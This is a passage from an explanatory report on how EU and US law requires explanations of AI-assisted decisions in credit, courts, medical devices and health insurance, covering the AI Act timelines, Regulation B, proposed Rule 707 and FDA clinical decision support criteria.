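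None of the three articles bans opaque models. A developer could argue that a neural network is transparent enough if it comes with good test results, clear instructions and a method for explaining individual outputs. A separate article requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, so accuracy does not replace the other duties.

The Act bans AI predictions that a person will commit a crime if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether or not the system is opaque. Even Rudin's readable rule that predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20 would probably be illegal if a European police force relied on it alone. But a system like Robodebt might fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people.

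Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to the uses in justice, benefits and credit from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

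The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The new regulation does not list it among the postponed provisions, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A person who asks for an explanation before then may have to argue that the right is already in force.

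The Act will generally cover a high-risk system that was already in use before these dates only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank could keep an unchanged credit model outside these rules, but it would still have to answer requests under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit

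American credit law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, long before anyone used neural networks to assess loans. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant scored too low or did not meet its internal standards.

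The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It also suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. For a scoring system, it accepts several ways to select the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. The choice can matter, as these invented figures show:

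| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Shortfall | Average among all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 42 | 12 | 52 | 22 |
| Debt compared with income | 20 | 36 | 16 | 38 | 18 |
| Years in current job | 12 | 15 | 3 | 16 | 4 |

Debt is the most important reason under the first method, while payment history is the most important under the second. When there are dozens of factors and the notice has room for only four, the choice of method could also determine which ones the applicant learns about. SHAP values have the same weakness because they also depend on the comparison group.

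A neural network has no list of points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to find the principal reasons for a decision. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding the model is no defence. It also warned that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of any post-hoc explanation they rely on, which may be impossible for some models.

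The Bureau can withdraw guidance like this, and it withdrew dozens of documents in May 2025. But the Act and the regulation themselves require specific reasons, so the duty to give them does not depend on a circular.

This is the clearest example of a duty that lenders cannot escape by being accurate. Even if a network predicted every default correctly, the lender would still have to tell each rejected applicant why they were refused. A lender that cannot identify the main reasons for a network's decision cannot lawfully use the network to refuse credit, so this duty comes closer to a ban on opaque models than anything in the AI Act.

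The notice can be very short, however. According to the commentary, a lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently, or why moving makes someone less likely to repay. Vredenburgh's right to explanation would require the lender to give both the rule and the reasons for it. American law requires lenders to name the facts that mattered, which helps an applicant find a mistake in the file but does little to help them challenge the rule.

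### AI output as evidence

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, in the United States, comes closest to letting accuracy replace an explanation. Federal judges can already examine whether an expert witness's method is reliable, including when the expert relies on AI. But someone who knows nothing about how a program works might present its output without an expert, such as a police employee who runs a face recognition search and reports the match. The rule would require such output to meet the same standards as expert testimony.

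A revised draft in the May report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) would require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note says that if nobody can explain the process, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. But an expert could still establish reliability by describing how developers trained the system and citing validation studies in which it made few mistakes.

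This is close to London's position and has similar conditions. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether the tests resemble actual use, and whether independent researchers have had access to the system. These conditions matter because a low error rate can mislead. If a face recognition program wrongly matches only 1 person in 10,000, a search through photographs of a million innocent people will produce about 100 false matches.

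The note also recognises that a good test record cannot replace everything an expert does in court. Lawyers can cross-examine a person but not a program, so the note suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that a machine's output is reliable.

The rule may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee published an earlier version for comment in August 2025. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports objections that this version would cover too much ordinary evidence, such as location data, and that poorer litigants could not afford the experts. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the revised draft and asked for more advice. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts invited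 to a meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the output of ordinary software.

Even if adopted, Rule 707 would not help someone like Loomis. The Federal Rules of Evidence do not bind state courts, and most of them do not apply at sentencing in federal courts. A judge could therefore consult an unexplained score when choosing a sentence, even if the rule had kept that score from the jury.

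### Who must explain what

| Rule | Who must explain | What they must explain | To whom | Can accuracy excuse silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin | Judge | Factors other than the score that support the sentence | Defendant, on the record | No, but the score's method may stay secret |
| Houston ruling | School district | Enough for a teacher to check a score used for dismissal | Teacher | No |
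| SyRI ruling | Dutch state | Enough about the risk model for others to check it | Affected people and courts | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation responsible for the automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Person who asks | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from December 2027 for justice, benefits and credit) | Developer | How to interpret and oversee the system, including its limits | Institution using it | No |
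| AI Act, Article 86 (start date unclear in practice) | Institution using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Affected person who asks | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender | Specific principal reasons for refusal | Applicant | No |
| Proposed Rule 707 (not adopted) | Party offering the AI output | How the system reliably produced the result | Judge | Sometimes, if validation shows a low error rate |

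## What regulators require of medical AI

In the United States, a company can sell a neural network that looks for tumours without explaining its results, whereas a lender must by law be able to say why its model refused a loan. The company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that the network is safe and effective for its intended use. European device law is also based on evidence of performance, and the AI Act will add transparency requirements in 2028. In the United States, explanation matters most for a different kind of software, which advises doctors and can avoid FDA review if they can check its advice themselves.

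### How the FDA authorises AI devices

The evidence a maker needs depends on how risky and how new its device is. There are three main routes:

- For a premarket notification, also called a 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Most AI devices take this route.
- For a De Novo request, the maker of a new type of device with low or moderate risk shows that it is safe and effective. IDx-DR, the automatic eye test, reached the market this way.
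- For premarket approval, the maker of a high-risk device usually has to submit clinical trials.

FDA reviewers examine how the maker designed and tested its model, but none of the FDA's review routes requires the maker to explain how the model reached a particular output. This is close to London's position that testing can replace explanation. But many devices reach hospitals on weaker evidence than London wanted. For example, a company can often support a 510(k) application for a program that marks spots on lung scans by testing it on stored scans with known answers. If the program does as well as an older one, the FDA can clear it even if nobody has measured whether either program helps patients live longer.

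The FDA also accepts plans that describe how a maker will retrain a model and which tests each new version must pass. The maker can then release versions that fit the plan without a new application. This gives hospitals some protection when a model changes, but passing a technical test does not show that patients do as well with the new version as they did in a trial of the old one.

### What makers tell users

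In June 2024, the FDA published joint principles on disclosure with the regulators of Canada and the United Kingdom. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) recommends that makers tell users about:

- the device's purpose, its intended users and patients, and its place in the clinic's work
- the training and test data, including any groups of patients with too few records
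- its performance, known biases and ways of failing
- how to test it locally, and when it has changed

The regulators also want makers to disclose a model's "logic", meaning how it reached an output, but only when it is "available and easily understood". The maker of an opaque network can therefore follow the principles without disclosing the logic. The advice on local testing may help patients more than disclosing the logic would, since one such test showed that an X-ray network missed nearly all edema at Stanford.

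These principles build on a set the same regulators agreed in 2021, which included focusing on how well people and AI perform together. That is a better target than the model's accuracy alone, because clinicians in the experiments often followed wrong advice. The World Health Organization gives explanation more weight. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, it made explainability part of one of its six ethical principles, while accepting that a more explainable model might be less accurate.

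None of this guidance is binding, and makers have often published much less than it recommends. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed public FDA documents for 692 AI devices authorised by 2023. The documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests for only 3.6% of the devices, their age for about 18%, and detailed performance results for 46%. The FDA may have received information that it did not publish. But a hospital that relies on the public documents often cannot tell whether anyone tested a network on patients like its own, the comparison Blackman and colleagues wanted doctors to make.

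### Software that doctors can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, this includes certain programs that support clinical decisions. A program has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
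2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, not patients, with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Criterion 1 excludes any network that reads X-rays, mammograms or heart tracings. The makers of Transpara and IDx-DR could not avoid FDA review, however well they explained their systems.

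For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that makers identify the patient information the software uses and describe its method, data and validation results in plain language. It also recommends showing the doctor relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing. The FDA illustrates the criterion with a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's record to practice guidelines. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current guidance, also includes a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram. This program reads the radiologist's report and other records, not the image. The FDA does not specify what type of model it uses, but it could be a neural network trained on past cases.

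| | Kidney-failure program | Mammogram follow-up program |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Applies practice guidelines | Algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites |
| Inputs | Clearly identified | Not adequately disclosed |
| Evidence | Guidelines with details of the studies behind them | Summary results, with too little detail about the patients and the separation of training and test data |
| Reasons for this patient's result | How the patient's facts match the guidelines | No information about which facts mattered most |
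| Meets Criterion 4? | Yes | No |

A kidney specialist could see that the first program suggested dialysis at home because the patient met a guideline's conditions, then reject the suggestion because the patient has nobody to help. A doctor using the second program would see a suggestion, such as an extra scan, but not know whether it came from the patient's age, her family history or a phrase in the report.

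The maker of the mammogram program might still meet Criterion 4 with a neural network by listing the inputs, describing the data fully and reporting which facts most influenced each suggestion. The FDA mentions machine learning among the methods a maker might describe, and does not ask for a model that people can read. But a list of influential facts from a method such as SHAP may not match what would change the network's output. The Act requires that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and an unfaithful list would not show them that basis. The guidance suggests that some makers should test whether doctors can use the information, but it includes no test of whether an explanation is faithful.

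Software without an opaque model can also fail Criterion 4. In another of the FDA's examples, a program ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. It fails because the doctor cannot read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient.

### Urgent decisions and the 2026 revision

The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet Criterion 4, even if it shows its reasoning. Doctors may have no time to read that reasoning, and the FDA's position rests partly on the fact that people under time pressure are more likely to follow a computer's suggestion without checking it. MYCIN could show every rule it had used, but it would probably fail the criterion when advising on meningitis because treatment is urgent. The FDA also lists software that raises sepsis alarms as a device, so publishing the formula behind Epic's sepsis model would not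 have exempted it.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026. The previous version, from 2022, had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA made substantial changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual, and that its commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

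The FDA still interprets Criterion 3 as requiring a list of options, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, it would not enforce them against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still regulate the same program if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. National Law Review points out that many medical decisions could count as urgent, so makers of such software may still have to seek authorisation. A correction on 29 January removed leftover references to urgency from the section on Criterion 3, but urgency still counts under Criterion 4.

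Software that fails the criteria is still legal, but it remains a device, and its maker may need to give the FDA evidence that it works. American law therefore treats explanation and proof of performance partly as substitutes. The FDA leaves the checking to doctors when they can check the advice themselves, and otherwise keeps its power to review the software.

This arrangement relies on doctors noticing mistakes, which the health workers in Nigeria found hard even though they could read every recommendation. An exempt program can also correctly follow an outdated guideline, and a doctor who checks only that the patient matches the guideline will approve the wrong treatment. Criterion 4 gives makers a good reason to show their sources, but it is not evidence that patients do better when doctors see those sources.

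### Clinical evidence in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to support their claims with a clinical evaluation, a structured review of evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. For most AI devices, a private organisation known as a notified body checks this evidence before the device goes on sale. The highest-risk devices generally need a clinical investigation, in which researchers test the device on people. Makers of other devices can often rely on existing clinical data, so a device can go on sale without a randomised trial.

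The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) advises on how these rules apply to AI. It says the clinical data must represent the device's intended use, and the training and test data must represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition. Makers should also check whether the model performs worse for some groups of patients, including after the device goes on sale. These requirements address the risk that good average performance hides poor results for a small group.

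The Medical Device Regulation also requires makers to explain a device's purpose, operation and limits to users. The AI Act will require them to make outputs interpretable and allow human oversight, but it will not add requirements for clinical investigations, according to Mondaq's *New guidance on the interplay between medical device regulations*. Makers will therefore have to prove performance mainly under device law and provide explanations mainly under the AI Act.

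MDCG interprets the two laws together as making explainability a legal requirement. It says makers must ensure that hospitals can understand the logic, limits and behaviour of a device's AI. This is stronger than the American principles, which call for the logic only when it is available. But MDCG does not say how closely an explanation must match the model's calculation, so a maker might offer heatmaps as tools for interpretation, despite their weaknesses.

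### Medical devices after the 2026 changes

The EU nearly removed most of these extra duties for medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the devices to a part of the AI Act where the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly, though the Commission could have added similar requirements to device law later. In separate negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament also wanted to move devices out of the main high-risk rules.

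Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued against the move because device law tests safety and performance but does not fully address biased training data, lack of transparency or unequal results for different groups. Device law also focuses on makers, while many risks arise when a hospital starts using the software. The AI Act gives hospitals duties of their own, such as monitoring a system and training staff to use it.

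The final agreement in May kept medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a device counts as high-risk under the Act if it needs an outside assessment under device law, as most AI devices do. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the industry had wanted a single set of requirements within device law. The industry did gain a way to reduce duplication, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law gives equivalent protection.

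The Commission's December proposal is part of a wider revision of device law. It was still with the Council, which represents the member states, in November 2026, according to BILL's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*. The German Medical Association (2026) wants lawmakers either to drop the change or to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including users' duties, into the device regulation. If the Council and Parliament accept the proposal without that amendment, European rules for medical AI could return to a standard based mainly on safety and performance before the transparency duties take effect.

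### Whether patients gain a right to explanation

Under the current text of the AI Act, most patients will not gain its individual right to explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, with one exception. Medical devices are usually classed as high-risk because they fall under the product laws in Annex I instead. A patient whose cancer diagnosis depended on an AI scan therefore has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's role, unless the system also has a use listed in Annex III.

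Annex III covers some decisions about care, including health insurance pricing, which emergency patients to treat first, and eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that a local authority uses to allocate limited hours of home care. Someone who receives too few hours could therefore have a right to an explanation that a patient with a disputed diagnosis lacks.

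This difference fits Vredenburgh's argument, because an authority that distributes home care applies rules to people and a doctor making a diagnosis does not.

The GDPR is unlikely to guarantee patients an explanation of an AI-assisted diagnosis. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that its rules on automated decisions usually do not apply when a doctor makes the final decision. The doctor's involvement is meant to protect the patient, but it can weaken the patient's claim to an explanation. The SCHUFA ruling leaves some room to argue that the rules still apply when a doctor nearly always follows a score, because that doctor resembles a lender who relies heavily on one.

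### What doctors must tell patients

European device law explicitly requires informed consent when researchers test a device on people. For ordinary treatment, doctors' duties come mainly from national or state medical law. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives and about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. By that standard, a patient might need to know that a test misses 13 of every 100 cases, or that nobody has tested it on people with their condition, but the network's weights would not help them decide.

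Few laws specifically require doctors to tell patients about AI, though Texas has required health practitioners since September 2025 to disclose when they use it for diagnosis. Patients may most want to know why the AI reached its result, which this disclosure does not explain. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose system gives a lung nodule an 87% chance of being cancer and highlights part of the scan. When the patient asks why the system rated the nodule as likely cancer, the radiologist cannot answer.

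Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, what its confidence means, where it performs poorly and what the alternatives are. The second item can be harder than it looks. Suppose the system gave correct probabilities in tests where half of the nodules were cancerous, but only 10% are cancerous at this hospital. If the network responds to cancerous and harmless nodules in the same way as before, a score of 87% now corresponds to a chance of about 43%:

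- Odds for a score of 87% in the tests: 0.87 / 0.13 ≈ 6.7
- Odds of cancer at the hospital before the scan: 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11
- Odds after the scan: 6.7 × 0.11 ≈ 0.74, or a chance of about 43%

This correction could affect a patient's decision about surgery far more than a heatmap would. The radiologist can make it without understanding the network, but needs to know how common cancer was in the test data. That is one reason makers should disclose this figure.

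### When an insurer's algorithm refuses care

Doctors and patients want the same result and can usually measure it, so medicine can rely on clinical trials, whereas courts have to rely more on reasons. But an insurer that refuses to pay for care is in some ways more like a parole board than a doctor, because the patient cannot opt out of the decision and the insurer saves money by refusing.

In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023, families alleged that the insurer UnitedHealth had used a program called nH Predict to stop paying for nursing care that elderly patients' doctors considered necessary. The company said the program did not make coverage decisions.

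An accurate prediction would not justify such a refusal. Suppose that half the patients with a certain injury need 10 days of nursing care and half need 18. A program that predicts 14 days is right on average, but an insurer that stops paying after 14 days cuts off half the patients four days early. If the program was trained on stays that insurers had cut short, even its average prediction would be too low, much as the pneumonia records understated the danger of asthma.

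The FDA will not usually test such a program, because the Cures Act also excludes administrative software that determines eligibility for health benefits. But other American laws require most employers' health plans to give patients the specific reasons for a refusal. If the plan considers the care medically unnecessary, it must explain how its terms apply to the patient's medical circumstances, or offer to do so free of charge. This explanation is closer to a justification than the list of factors a lender must provide.

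Private insurers that provide Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, must base decisions about whether care is necessary on each patient's circumstances. In 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said these insurers could use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but could not end nursing care based on that prediction alone.

European patients may have less protection against a private insurer than against a public authority. In its draft examples, the European Commission treats systems that assess eligibility for public healthcare as high-risk under Annex III. It places systems that check health insurance claims outside the insurance entry, which covers only risk assessment and pricing. If the final guidelines keep this distinction, a patient could ask for an explanation under Article 86 when AI raises the price of a policy, but might have to rely on the GDPR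 or national insurance law when AI helps reject a claim for treatment.
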